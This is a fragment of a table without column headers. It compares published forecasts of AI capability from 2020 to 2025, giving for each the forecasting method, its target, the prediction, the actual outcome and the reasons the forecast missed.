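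| Finnveden, 2020 | Loss, converted to compute | Near the maximum on GPT-3's tests | At least 3 orders of magnitude, more likely 5–6 | Average on trend up to GPT-4; lower bound held; the rest untested | None clearly, though better methods may hide a shortfall |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Parameters | 40% on MATH | 10^35 parameters | Minerva scored 50% with 5.4 × 10^11 | Fixed methods |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | Judgement | None | MATH 13%, MMLU 57% | 50% and 68% | No curve; they underestimated new methods |
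| Barnett, 2021 | Release date | 0.6 bits per character | Mean date December 2024 | Chinchilla came close on Wikipedia in 2023 | Fixed human line; the target was beyond human level |
| McAleese, 2023 | Compute, converted to loss | None | GPT-4 at 79.4% on MMLU | 86.4% | None; he guessed a quarter of the compute |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023 | Loss | Text that experts can't tell from a person's | Median date 2029 | Not yet due | None yet |
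| Epoch AI, 2023 | Compute | 80% on BIG-Bench | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Llama 3 70B passed 80% on the harder subset with a tenth of that | Fixed methods; models now write out their reasoning |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | Release date | None for these two tests | SWE-bench Verified 87%, Cybench 66% | 80.9% and 82% | Known curve, in part |
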